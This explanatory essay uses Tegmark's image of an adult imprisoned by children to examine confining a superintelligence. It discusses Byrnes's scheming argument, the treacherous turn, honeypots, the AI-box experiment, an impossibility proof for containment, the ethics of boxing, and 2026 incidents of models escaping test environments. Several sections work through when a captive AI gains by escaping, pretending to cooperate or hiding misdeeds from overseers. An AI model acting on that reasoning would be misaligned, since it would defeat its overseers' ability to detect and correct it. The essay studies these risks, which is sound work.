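# An Adult Imprisoned by Children as an Analogy for Confining Superintelligence

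## Tegmark's adult locked up by five-year-olds

The adult imprisoned by children is a thought experiment about controlling artificial intelligence, in which the reader plays the AI and small children play humanity. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives his version in the fourth chapter of *Life 3.0* (2017), a book for general readers about the future of AI. A mysterious disease has killed everybody on Earth over the age of five except you. A group of kindergartners has locked you in a prison cell and given you the task of helping humanity flourish. Tegmark asks what you would do, and guesses that you would try to get out even if you sincerely wanted the children to do well.

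Vernor Vinge and James Barrat, among others, had put the reader in the prisoner's place before Tegmark did. In all these images the captive stands for a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every field, and the captors stand for the people overseeing it. Tegmark defines superintelligence as "general intelligence far beyond human level" and intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals. He means this to be neutral about the goals, so a skilled poisoner counts as intelligent just as a skilled doctor does. The difference in ability between captive and captors is the capability gap. Using five-year-olds and an adult makes the gap vivid because adult readers were once five themselves.

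### The Omegas and Prometheus

The scene is part of a longer story. In the book's prelude, the Omegas, a secretive team inside a technology company, build an AI nicknamed Prometheus. They focus on making it good at programming AI systems, reasoning that it can then redesign itself and pick up other skills later. When they start it at nine on a Friday morning, it is slightly worse than they are at this work but vastly faster. It finishes its first redesign within the hour, and by two in the afternoon the fifth version far exceeds the team's benchmarks. Over the following years, the Omegas use Prometheus to make money, build a media empire, spread new technology around the world and finally take political control of the planet.

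All this time the Omegas keep Prometheus boxed, which means confined so that it can affect the world only through narrow channels that they watch. Their machine room has no internet connection, but Prometheus can learn from a local copy of much of the web. Its only output is messages and documents sent to a computer the team controls. The programs it writes for outside work run in a separate box, a simulated computer with almost everything stripped out. For a transcription job, the program receives one audio file and produces one text file. The system then erases the memory and reinstalls the program, so nothing carries over to the next job.

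The Omegas take these precautions because they do not know how Prometheus's goals will change as it rewrites itself, and the precautions are expensive. The team had hoped to soon earn $10 billion from computer games, but they rule out games because a game needs full access to the player's machine. They also rule out most other commercial software, a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Instead of building robotic factories that Prometheus could control directly, they hire scientists and engineers in several countries and give them Prometheus's research reports under false names. In his fifth chapter, Tegmark generalizes that the more the captors fear a breakout, the less of the AI's technology they can use.

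In the prelude, Prometheus stays confined. Chapter 4 retells the same events from Prometheus's perspective, and Tegmark uses the kindergartners there to explain why an AI in that position would want to get out.

### Why a friendly captive would leave

Tegmark starts by supposing that the Omegas have programmed Prometheus to help humanity flourish, by some reasonable criterion, as fast as possible. The adult in the cell has the same benign goal, but without the explicit demand for speed. That demand matters a good deal because most of the problems in the cell are delays.

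The adult would first try explaining to the children what to do, which turns out to be frustratingly slow. In Tegmark's example of farming, the obvious way to teach the children to plant food is to go outside and show them, but they won't allow it because the adult might overpower them and not go back to the cell. The adult has to give them instructions instead, and since they can't read, must teach them to read before writing the first to-do list. Power tools would help, and the adult could teach the children to use them from inside the cell if they brought the tools in. They refuse because they don't understand the tools well enough to be confident that the adult couldn't use them to escape.

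The children sensibly veto whatever they judge to be a breakout risk, and anything they do not understand might be one. But they most need the adult's help with things they do not understand, so the rule blocks much of the help that made the adult worth consulting. A less careful rule would be less safe, while a more cautious one would block even more of that help.

Tegmark then predicts, "I bet you'll try to break out of your cell". He reasons that leaving improves the adult's chances of accomplishing the goal, while the children's meddling merely slows things down. He means the argument to work without appealing to boredom or resentment. A reader who imagines the cell may well supply both, and they probably add to the scene's persuasive force, since almost anyone would want to leave a prison, whatever their goals. Tegmark is aware of this danger. Just before the scene, he allows that an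 AI with something like human emotions might see itself as an unfairly enslaved god, but he warns against assuming that Prometheus has such feelings.

The analogy depends on the idea of an instrumental goal, something wanted because it helps to achieve something else. Tegmark explains the idea in his seventh chapter with the example of eating. Evolution shaped organisms to replicate, and animals that starve do not replicate, so animals seek food. An observer of early bacteria could not have foreseen the whole range of human goals but could safely have predicted that getting nutrients would be among them. Tegmark credits Steve Omohundro, a physicist and AI researcher, with applying this reasoning to superintelligent AI in a 2008 essay, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom with developing it further. Resources and freedom of action make a very wide range of final goals easier to reach. Escaping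 the cell is an instrumental goal of this kind, because it would help the adult whether they wanted to feed the children or rob them.

So even a captive with good intentions may try to escape. This is the main thing the scene adds to the more familiar worry about a misaligned AI, one with aims its makers did not intend and would reject. If a captive who wants what the captors want has a reason to leave, a misaligned captive has at least as much reason.

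The same reasoning applies to the Omegas. Prometheus began by doubling their money every eight hours through online piecework. The takeover that followed was very slow by Prometheus's standards, because the team insisted on staying in control. Prometheus has two reasons to escape, since doing so would speed up the solutions to humanity's problems and leave less time for somebody else to wreck the plan.

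Tegmark uses birth control to argue that Prometheus might not stay loyal to the people who gave it its goal. People evolved a desire for sex because sex led to reproduction, yet people who understand this still use contraception. They follow the desire and have no special reason to serve the process that produced it. In the same way, an AI that knows the Omegas wrote its goal could pursue the goal and disregard the Omegas. The comparison shows that knowing where a goal came from creates no loyalty to the source. It does not rule out loyalty, since designers might make deference to themselves part of the goal, whereas evolution never gave people a goal of deferring to their genes.

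The scene makes it easy to miss that the children cannot see the prisoner's intentions. A kind adult and a dangerous one would both ask for the door to be opened and promise to help. Readers imagine themselves in the cell and know their own intentions, so the children's vetoes look to them like an obstacle to a good outcome. The Omegas are in the children's position with an AI whose goals may have shifted since they wrote them.

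### Wanting out and getting out

The passage contains two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that the captive would want to leave, which depends on its goals. The second is that it would succeed if it tried, which depends on how much more capable it is than its captors and how secure the cell is.

Tegmark writes that Prometheus "will probably" attempt to break out, and he says only that he would bet on the adult doing the same. Elsewhere in the book he describes AIs that might not try. Discussing a future in which people keep a superintelligence confined for their own use, he notes that it might be "happy to be enslaved" because its designers programmed it to like its position. In the seventh chapter he describes research on corrigibility, which tries to give an AI a goal system under which it does not mind people shutting it down and changing its goals.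 He also describes an approach in which the AI tries to satisfy its owner's wishes while remaining unsure what they are. Such an AI should let its owner switch it off, since the owner has presumably seen a mistake that the AI has not. Both approaches concern shutdown more than confinement, and Tegmark presents them as hopes, not working methods. But an AI built in either way might respect the children's "no", or treat it as information about what they want, so sharing their goal would not automatically lead it to attempt an escape.

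Tegmark states the second claim more strongly in some cases than in others. The adult might break out by force, especially if five-year-olds built the cell. Otherwise the adult might sweet-talk a guard, or trick the children into handing over something they don't realize could help with an escape. Tegmark says the less intelligent jailers have not anticipated any of these methods, and he concludes that a confined superintelligence "may well" outwit its human jailers in a similar way. For Prometheus he goes further and calls escape "highly likely". He imagines it escaping by manipulating an overseer, exploiting weaknesses in computer security or recruiting unwitting people outside.

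Tegmark's "highly likely" applies only to the Omegas' box. He bases it on several glaring flaws that even he and the reader can find in their security, which leaves open how a box without those flaws would fare. He does think a more careful team would remain exposed, partly because an AI with superhuman powers of persuasion could win over a whole group, and partly because no human can imagine the best escape plans. The second reason counts equally against every box anyone could build, so it doesn't help in judging how much safer a better one would be.

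The rest of the book is more cautious than the scene. In chapter 5 Tegmark calls breakout "hard to prevent", yet he includes lasting human control of a confined superintelligence among the twelve long-term outcomes he thinks worth considering. He asks readers to take the chapter 4 scenarios "with a grain of salt" and says he chose the fast and dramatic ones because nobody can rule them out, not because they are the most likely. The speed matters to the analogy because Prometheus goes from below human level to far above it in days, which puts the Omegas in the children's position almost at once. Tegmark acknowledges that experts disagree sharply about whether progress would be that sudden, and the economist Robin Hanson criticised the book's emphasis on such scenarios in his review.

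### When an attempt pays

A small calculation shows how the captive's wish to leave depends on its values. The numbers are illustrative, since Tegmark gives none.

Suppose the adult cares only about how well the children do. Helping them is worth 20 from the cell and 100 once free. A failed escape attempt is worth 0, because the children stop listening altogether. If the chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth 100*p* on average, so the adult should try to leave as soon as *p* exceeds 20%, even though an attempt at only slightly better odds would fail nearly four times in five. At worse odds the adult does better to wait, and perhaps to seem content in the meantime, like the captive in Steven Byrnes's variant who pretends to cooperate with eight-year-olds.

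The threshold depends on the payoffs. If the children learned to make better use of advice, so that helping from the cell was worth 60, an escape attempt would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 60%. A wider capability gap would lower the threshold. A more capable adult could do more good outside, but the value of advice from the cell would rise much less, because it is limited by what five-year-olds can understand and will permit. If freedom were worth 1,000 and the cell still 20, the threshold would be 2%. The wider gap would presumably also raise the chance of success.

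Suppose the adult, with the original numbers, also objects to acting without the children's consent and subtracts 90 for doing so. Helping while free is then worth 10, which is less than the 20 available in the cell, so the adult stays even if escape is certain. The adult's abilities and the cell are the same as before, so the motive to leave depends on what the captive values and not on the capability gap alone.

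How the captive values consent matters too. A fixed penalty of 90 for acting without consent keeps the adult in the cell when freedom is worth 100. But if freedom is worth 1,000, subtracting 90 leaves 910, and an adult who was sure of getting out would go. For the restraint to hold as the capability gap grows, the weight on consent would have to grow with the good the captive could do by ignoring it, or the captive would have to treat consent as a condition that no amount of good can outweigh.

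## Byrnes's captive who pretends to cooperate with eight-year-olds

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now researches AI safety at the Astera Institute, uses a similar analogy in which the children are eight, slightly older than in Tegmark's scene. They hold a smart adult prisoner, who pretends to cooperate until escape is possible. In Tegmark's scene, a kind adult and a dangerous one would both ask the children to open the door, whereas Byrnes's captive hides the aim of escaping, so the children see only good behavior.

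Byrnes calls this behaviour scheming, which he defines in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) as pretending to be cooperative and docile while secretly looking for opportunities to escape control or do something catastrophic. An AI that behaves well for as long as it runs because it never finds an opportunity still counts as scheming. His claim is about what the AI would do if it could get away with it. Whether it ever could is a separate question, as it was for Tegmark's adult.

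In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the end of the pretence the treacherous turn, the moment when an AI that behaved well while weak turns on its overseers because it can now succeed. The wait could be long. *Sketching out a minimum environment to demonstrate the Treacherous Turn* notes that, besides defeating humanity, the AI would need enough robots and energy to run industry without people. In that essay the AI waits until it is certain of winning, which is probably longer than it needs to wait. Under the escape threshold worked out for Tegmark's adult, an attempt can be worthwhile at poor odds if the captive has little to gain by staying.

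### The usual agent debugging loop

Byrnes's argument is mainly about reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things, receives a score for the results and adjusts itself to score higher. The reward function is the part of the training program that calculates the score, so it shapes the goals the AI develops. Programmers often get this function wrong at first. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), a reply to the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, Byrnes gives the example of an AI playing a boat-racing game called Coast Runners. Its programmers wanted it to follow the course, but it earned points by spinning in circles while on fire.

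Programmers deal with such faults through what Byrnes calls "the usual agent debugging loop". They train the AI and see what it does. If they don't like the result, they turn it off, change the reward function or the training environment, and try again. With the boat, they might give points for passing markers along the course, or delete the objects it was circling to collect. Byrnes thinks this is a great approach now and will remain one for a while.

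The loop works only if the programmers can see the fault and can still switch the AI off afterwards. Byrnes expects a sufficiently good planner to defeat both conditions. If the AI has a goal its programmers did not intend, and knows that they shut down or edit AIs that show signs of this, it will plan around their intervention, just as somebody who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. It might hide the fault from them while it gathers resources and copies itself to computers they don't control. It would do this because they would interfere with its goal, even if it had no grudge against them.

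In the systems Byrnes has in mind, the AI chooses between plans using a learned estimate of how rewarding each would be. Training corrects that estimate only after the AI has acted, which makes the problem worse. A wrong estimate in a boat race leads to a bad race, but if the AI wrongly favors a plan to copy itself out of the laboratory, the copy will have left before training can correct the estimate.

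Byrnes therefore expects developers to produce increasingly impressive and profitable AIs for quite a while without solving the underlying problem. Then, at some level of capability, those AIs would rather suddenly threaten human existence. Similarly, the eight-year-olds could change the rules whenever they notice the adult doing something they dislike, and the adult would give them less trouble. They would see the same improvement whether the adult had accepted the rules or had only learned which behavior they notice.

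All this assumes that the AI still has an unwanted aim when it becomes good enough at planning to hide one. If the loop had already given it the right aims, it would have nothing to hide. Byrnes doubts that the loop would do this in time, based on an argument about punishment.

### What punishment teaches

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an AI visibly does and on the state of the outside world. He says almost every reward function in the research literature is behaviorist. Such a function can penalize only the lies and thefts that the overseers detect, so a penalty for lying works the same way as a penalty for getting caught lying. Since no overseer detects everything, training does not consistently reward following the rules, but it does consistently reward following them unless the AI can get away with breaking them. Byrnes expects the AI to end up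 with that latter motive.

Suppose the captive has 100 chances to steal food, and the children would notice 90 of the thefts. Each theft adds 1 to the captive's score, and each punishment subtracts 5. The captive scores 0 if it never steals, −350 if it steals every time, and 10 if it steals only when the children wouldn't notice. If the children become more watchful and would notice 99 thefts, the selective thief still scores 1, which is more than it would score by never stealing.

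The selective thief has to know which thefts the children will miss. A captive who can't tell loses an average of 3.5 per theft, and would do best to leave the food alone. So a captive won't learn "don't get caught" from imperfect detection alone. It must also judge well what its captors can see, which becomes more likely as the capability gap widens.

Byrnes thinks AIs can easily learn exceptions that affect their scores, so an AI may not settle on "never break the rules" just because it is simpler than a rule with an exception. His example is a game-playing program learning that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue. He also considers using AI assistants as extra guards. He grants that they might catch more misconduct but doesn't think they would remove the motive for it.

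He reached this view after some hesitation. In *Self-dialogue: Do behaviorist rewards make scheming AGIs?* (2025), he reports strong intuitions on both sides and writes out an argument between an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist points out that things which often come just before a reward start to seem good in themselves, even if the reward frequently doesn't follow. Byrnes still feels the urge to check his phone for "likes", for example, although there are usually none. If helpful behaviour usually earns a reward, an AI might come to value helpfulness in the same way. The pessimist answers that people who have enjoyed brownies all their lives still won't eat one they know is poisoned, because they understand what made the others worth eating. On this view, an AI that learned when being helpful doesn't lead to reward would pursue the reward instead.

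The optimist's point seems to me a matter of degree that the brownie doesn't settle.

The dialogue itself notes that people want both to feel good and to look after their children, and that the second desire can outweigh the first when they conflict. An AI that wanted both to get reward and to be helpful might behave well for the same reason, if its desire to help were strong enough.

Cheating when nobody is looking is also very different from escaping. Byrnes connects the two by arguing that a copy of the AI outside confinement would help with almost anything a reward function might measure. An AI trained to write great scientific papers, for example, could have its outside copy run experiments and hire ghostwriters. Escape is thus an instrumental goal, as it was for Tegmark's adult. Byrnes concedes that this argument is "not airtight", because training doesn't always find the most effective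 strategy.

### The punished prisoner

The captors might try to train the captive not to want to escape. They could leave a door apparently unlocked, watch from round the corner and punish the captive for trying it. Security researchers call such a trap a honeypot. Byrnes tests the idea on a man in prison who has tried to escape a few times and received harsh punishment each time. Later, a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open, and a bus is waiting to drive the prisoners to a country that won't extradite them. If punishment had removed the man's wish to leave, he would sit in the empty prison until the police came to lock him up again, a prediction Byrnes calls absurd.

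Byrnes explains the man's choice by saying that a rule-breaker has two separate ideas. Breaking the rules and getting away with it seems good to him, while breaking them and getting caught seems bad. Punishment teaches him that a particular attempt was a case of getting caught. He compares this to buying a lousy scone, which teaches the buyer about that scone but doesn't stop him wanting good ones.

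The captive wanted his freedom before anyone punished him, whereas an AI gets its wants largely from training. The example makes it plausible that punishing escape attempts would not remove an existing desire to escape. It gives no reason to think that training would create that desire, so the claim that it would still depends on the argument that escape is an instrumental goal.

The blogger Scott Alexander tells a similar story in *Nicholas Decker in Hell* (2026). Decker, an economics blogger, had compared making AI safe to making aircraft safe by patching particular faults as they appear. Alexander imagines him as the slave of huge but very slow demons who beat him whenever he tries to escape, until he stops trying. The demons then plan to make a million copies of him and give them super-strength. Decker asks whether the copies might revolt, and a demon reassures him that he hasn't attempted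 an escape in months, though all the demons' evidence comes from a time when they could still beat him. When Decker raises the problem again with an old scholar, the scholar clubs him for thinking that way and declares it solved.

Alexander is less sure than Byrnes about what punishment teaches. He describes a child punished for stealing cookies, who might learn to fear cookies and parents, to avoid getting caught, or to accept that there are rules. He suspects that training which rewards success and punishes detected cheating pushes an AI towards avoiding detection. But he cites early research suggesting that bad habits from one kind of training don't immediately spread to very different situations, and he thinks lasting ethics are hard but not impossible to instil.

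Byrnes still wants programmers to use honeypots as a check. Honeypots can also deter a captive who wants to leave but can't tell a trap from a real opportunity, though he expects very powerful AIs to tell the difference. Some recent models already flag possible tests in their output, although that is easier than reliably distinguishing tests from real situations.

### What a clean record is worth

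How much the children should learn from good behaviour depends on how often a faker would slip. To illustrate with numbers that are not Byrnes's, suppose the children start out thinking there is a 30% chance that the captive is faking, and then see 100 days without an incident. Suppose also that an honest captive never does anything that looks like a slip.

If a faker never slips, both kinds of captive were certain to produce this record, and the children should remain 30% sure. If a faker has a 1% chance of slipping each day, the chance of 100 clean days in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The children's suspicion should then fall to

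(0.30 × 0.37) ÷ (0.30 × 0.37 + 0.70) ≈ 14%.

After a year without a slip, the probability that the captive is only pretending to cooperate would be about 1%. If the daily chance of a slip were 0.1%, however, 100 days without one would lower that probability only to 28%.

The children don't know which kind of faker they might have. Suppose they split their 30% equally between one who never slips and one who slips on 1% of days. After 100 clean days, they should be about 23% sure that the captive is faking. More clean days would gradually rule out the careless faker but couldn't distinguish the careful one from a captive who is really cooperating, so their suspicion would never fall below about 18%. To lower it further, they would need another kind of evidence, such as evidence from examining what the captive is thinking.

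Punishing slips can also make the record less informative. If the captive responds to each punishment by hiding the next attempt better, slips become less likely, and the children learn less from a month without slips late in the captivity than from one at the start.

### The sordid stumble

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that a misaligned AI would reach the stage of never slipping without being noticed first. Instead of a treacherous turn, he proposes a "sordid stumble", in which an AI with bad values reveals them before it is good enough at deception to hide them, because its early attempts to deceive are clumsy. In the example, the captive would slip often at first, and the captors would have a good chance of noticing while they could still act.

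Byrnes answers the general hope that trouble will build up gradually with what he calls the King Lear problem. Shakespeare's Lear gives his kingdom to two daughters who profess to love him, and they turn on him once they have it. Byrnes observes that a country doesn't necessarily see a feeble coup attempt, then a slightly stronger one, and so on until one succeeds, because people often delay a coup until they expect to win. Danger can therefore grow without producing steadily worse incidents.

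The reply shows that an early warning isn't guaranteed, but it only partly answers Goertzel. Coup plotters are adults who learned to lie long before, while Goertzel is talking about an AI that is still learning. Some plotters also misjudge their chances or confide in the wrong person. An AI could make similar mistakes while its abilities were uneven.

Byrnes acknowledges that AIs slip up, and says that o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, "lies a bunch" and that its lies are really obvious. But he worries that developers, who know how to train away obvious faults, may mistake the disappearance of those faults for a cure. A slip protects the captors if they treat it as evidence about what the captive wants, but if they merely punish it, the captive may only learn to slip up less often.

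### Which AIs the argument is about

Byrnes counts the apparent kindness of 2025's language models as some real evidence in their favour, with caveats, and doesn't think it was simply an act. They got most of their abilities by learning to predict human writing, and so picked up human habits, including decent ones. Most people who act kindly aren't hiding complete indifference to whether others live or die, so he thinks it reasonable to extend some of the same trust to a model that imitates them.

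Byrnes's argument is about future agents that would get their abilities mainly from reinforcement learning. These would have no such inheritance, and he expects them to be callous unless somebody invents a reward function that makes kindness seem good to them in itself. He believes the human brain contains something like this, which responds to people's own thoughts and motives as well as their visible actions, and he is trying to work out how it functions. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he likewise makes his forecast conditional on there being no conceptual breakthrough.

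Byrnes says his argument would apply equally to language models if their competence came overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning, which he thought was not true in 2025. He did see warning signs in models trained with rewards for answers a computer can check, since these often lied and cheated. He argues that more of this training would dilute the good influence of human writing. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue more cautiously that AIs as capable as people could learn to act deceptively if developers trained them like the leading models of the time, because deception would earn them more reward.

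In February 2026, Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and shares Byrnes's pessimism, told him in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026) that coding agents had become far more capable while remaining "so friendly and submissive", and that this had slightly changed his mind. Byrnes answered that he expects more powerful AIs to have a quite different disposition because they will work differently. If they do work differently, the behavior of current agents, good or bad, is weak evidence about whether his forecast is right.

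## The dispute over whether a superintelligence can be boxed

People were arguing about boxing long before Tegmark wrote about the kindergartners. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, thought that people could confine superhuman machines, physically or by rules, and examine and use their results safely. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge disagreed. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, exchanging only limited data with masters who think a million times more slowly. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally free the prisoner.

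At that ratio, five years of the prisoner's thinking would take about two and a half minutes of the masters' time, enough for them to read perhaps a page. The prisoner would have a long time to write each message but few chances to see how the masters react. If escape depended on learning their habits by trial and error, the extra speed would help much less than one might expect from the ratio. It would help more if the prisoner already knew a lot about people, as Tegmark's Prometheus did from its copy of much of the web.

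Vinge's prisoner is only a very fast human, which he called "weak superhumanity". He expected a stronger kind to differ in quality as well as speed, and doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even after a thousand years of thinking. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat described a prisoner closer to this stronger kind in his book *Our Final Invention* (2013). The reader wakes up in a prison guarded by talking mice. Barrat asks how the prisoner would escape, and how the prisoner would feel about the mice after learning that the mice were its creators. Vinge's slow masters could in principle understand their prisoner's advice given enough time, but the mice could never check most of what their prisoner told them.

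### What a box is for

People who favor boxing mostly want time to test an AI before it can affect anything important. Few expect the box to hold a superintelligence forever. Developers could put the AI in a simulated world, see how it behaves, and correct or delete it if they dislike the result. But as Byrnes's captive illustrates, an AI that recognizes the simulation can behave well until it gets out.

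A box could also serve as a second barrier in case training fails. Bostrom distinguished capability control, which limits what an AI can do, from motivation selection, which shapes its goals. He put boxing in the first group and recommended such methods only as a supplement to the second. A box that sometimes fails may still be worth having as a supplement. If training leaves a 10% chance that a new AI is misaligned, and the box would hold half of the misaligned ones, the chance that a misaligned AI gets out falls to 5%. But if the developers trust the box and become careless about training, so that the chance of misalignment rises to 20%, the chance that a misaligned AI gets out is 10%, the same as with careful training and no box.

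The main difficulty is that any channel that lets useful answers out also lets the AI influence people. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), the computer scientists Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and their co-authors write that any communication with the AI carries some risk, but that sealing it in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, would mean giving up its benefits. They mention a compromise suggested by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which is to limit the AI to yes-or-no answers.

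Yes-or-no answers leave less room for persuasion, but the captive can still use them to influence the captors considerably. Twenty answers can pick out one possibility from more than a million. Even one answer can make a decision for the captors if they ask which of two drugs to manufacture, cannot judge the drugs themselves, and act on the reply.

The captors are safer when they can check an answer without trusting whoever gave it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its Fable 5.2 model took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, writing it in a form that a computer can check line by line. Captors could accept such a proof without understanding it or trusting its author, whereas Tegmark's children had to veto whatever they didn't understand. Advice on stopping an epidemic has no comparable test, and problems like that are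 among the main reasons for wanting a superintelligence.

A company that keeps its AI in a safe box might also lose to competitors. Vinge argued that rules strict enough to make an AI safe would leave it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favor the more dangerous machines. He was writing about rules built into the AI's mind, but a company whose boxed AI could release only proofs would face the same pressure from a rival selling general advice.

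### The AI-box experiment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI safety researchers, devised a game in 2002 for people who felt sure they would never release a boxed AI. Two people talk by text chat. One plays the AI and the other plays a gatekeeper who can let it out. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper decides to release the AI before time runs out, and otherwise the gatekeeper wins.

Yudkowsky's rules favored the gatekeeper. The AI player could not offer anything of value in the real world in exchange for release. The gatekeeper could resist by any means, including flatly refusing to be convinced, but had to keep talking for at least two hours. The players agreed to reveal only the outcome, and Yudkowsky has never published the transcripts.

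He played five times, against people who had approached him, and in a 2008 essay he reported three releases and two failures. Justin Corwin, who also played the game, ran 26 experiments with no time limit, and chose and approached the gatekeepers himself. In *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Bloom and Multicore report that both men got out on "many - but not all" occasions.

The releases refute the claim that no sensible person would ever open the box. An ordinary human played the AI, and a superintelligence would presumably argue better. But the releases are weak evidence of how often real overseers would give in. If Yudkowsky's five opponents had been a random sample, three releases would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. The opponents were volunteers interested enough to seek him out, which could have made them easier or harder to persuade than a trained guard.

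The gatekeepers also knew that they were talking to a person and that releasing him would harm nobody. Some may have let him out for reasons that would not apply to a real AI, but nobody else can tell without the transcripts. A real guard, however, would have far more than one conversation with the AI. If each conversation had only a one in a thousand chance of ending in release, the AI would more likely than not be out after about 700 conversations.

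The game also tests an unusually weak design, because one person can open the box based on a chat alone. Suppose that three overseers had to agree, and that each had a 60% chance of giving in. If their decisions were independent, all three would give in about 22% of the time. The decisions would not be independent if the same argument worked on everyone, which is what Tegmark feared from an AI able to win over a whole group. Yudkowsky's and Corwin's runs do not test this, because each had only one gatekeeper.

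### A proof about perfect containment

Alfonseca and colleagues tried to settle the question with mathematics. They supposed that the captors have a perfect box and want to know whether it is safe to let a particular program act on the world. The captors would need a checker that takes any program and its input and always correctly determines whether running the program will harm people. The paper proves that no such checker can exist.

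The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given program will stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this in every case. For any proposed halting checker, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker would also solve the halting problem:

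1. Assume that the harm checker exists, always finishes and is always right.
2. Take any program T and any input. Write a new program that first runs T on that input, sealed off from the world, and then carries out an action that harms people.
3. The new program reaches the harmful action only if T stops. Since running T in isolation harms nobody, the new program does harm if T stops and does none if T runs forever.
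4. Give the new program to the harm checker. Its answer reveals whether T stops.

The same trick would work for every T and every input, so the harm checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can do this, so the harm checker cannot exist.

For example, T could search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. The checker would have to settle the conjecture to tell whether "run T, then do harm" is dangerous. Other choices of T would require it to settle other mathematical questions, with no limit on their difficulty.

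The paper extends its argument from programs in general to a superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence can run any program an ordinary computer can, on inputs as complicated as the world. It concludes that no single procedure can contain such a machine in every case, where containing it means stopping it when it would do harm and otherwise letting it act.

Under the second half of that definition, captors who never let any program run would not have solved the problem, even though they would keep everyone safe, because they would also stop harmless programs. A more useful rule would be to run only programs that have been proved safe. A checker applying this rule can always finish, by giving up after a set time, and need never approve a harmful program. The theorem implies that it will also reject some harmless programs, but not that it will reject many.

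Researchers can also settle particular cases of a problem that has no general solution. The paper itself gives the example of busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No general method can identify them all, and when the paper appeared, mathematicians had yet to resolve about 40 of the programs with five internal states. In 2024 an online collaboration finished the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

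Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers already prove safety properties of restricted kinds of software, such as train scheduling systems, but argue that a superintelligence good enough to help with epidemics or poverty could not work within such restrictions. That may well be right, but it does not follow from the theorem. It is a judgment about what people will want from the AI, and so returns to the trade-off between usefulness and security.

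The theorem also has nothing to do with the capability gap, since it applies to ordinary software. The paper notes that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a nuclear war, yet people reasonably use their phones anyway. It expresses doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. There are grounds for that doubt, but they don't come from the theorem. Even if the halting problem had a solution, a real harm checker would still have to define harm and predict how people would react to what the AI did. The proof avoids both tasks by assuming that a harmful action and a precise definition of harm are already given.

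### Whether boxing would be wrong

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, accepts that boxing would probably reduce the risk somewhat, but he argues in *We Shouldn't "Box" Superintelligent AIs* (2023) that it may be morally wrong. If a superintelligence has the same moral status as a human being, boxing it means imprisoning an innocent person. Testing it in a fake world would add deception and constant surveillance. He compares it to Truman Burbank in the film *The Truman Show*, the only person who doesn't know that his whole life is a television program.

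The objection depends on the AI's moral status, and Schwitzgebel does not expect philosophers to agree about that. Some tie moral status to the capacity to suffer, others to rationality or social relationships. Developers might therefore box a superintelligence without knowing whether they were violating a person's rights or testing a machine that feels nothing.

One reply is that societies sometimes confine innocent people to protect others, as in a quarantine. Schwitzgebel raises this point and agrees that boxing might sometimes be justified, but only against very large risks, and only by government agencies answerable to courts that recognize the AI's possible rights. The risks could easily be large enough. He thinks even a one in a hundred thousand chance of global catastrophe deserves to be taken seriously. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, that chance amounts to an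 expected 80,000 deaths, and most people would accept confining one innocent person for a while to prevent that many.

It is harder to show that the confinement would be temporary. A quarantine ends when the incubation period is over or a test comes back negative. If a misaligned AI can imitate a good one, its captors may never have a test they can rely on, and Alfonseca and colleagues quote Yampolskiy's view that an AI should never leave the box. Permanently confining somebody who has done nothing wrong is much harder to defend than quarantine, so the moral case for boxing depends partly on whether researchers can find a way to tell what the AI wants.

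One reader replied to the post that parents restrict their children for the children's own safety and everyone else's, and that cleverness does not make someone morally mature. This reverses the roles in Tegmark's scene by making humans the parents. Schwitzgebel also compares humans to parents, but he thinks they would owe an AI person special care because they had created it, including the freedom to develop values different from their own. If they find that too dangerous, he says, they should not create one.

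### Confinement in 2026

AI companies have already seen some boxes fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI responded by halting parts of its training for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold in mid-August.

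A second pause followed in the autumn. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reported that a research model had gained limited internet access, and that the company had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Vinge's prisoner would have more than a year to think in those 35 seconds.

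EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that isolated computing environments alone had not been enough to contain the models. OpenAI now also monitors every internal use in which a model has access to tools. These models had nothing like an adult's advantage over five-year-olds, so a box can fail without a vast capability gap. But after both incidents OpenAI stopped its training runs and repaired its safeguards, which it might not have been able to do with a superintelligence.

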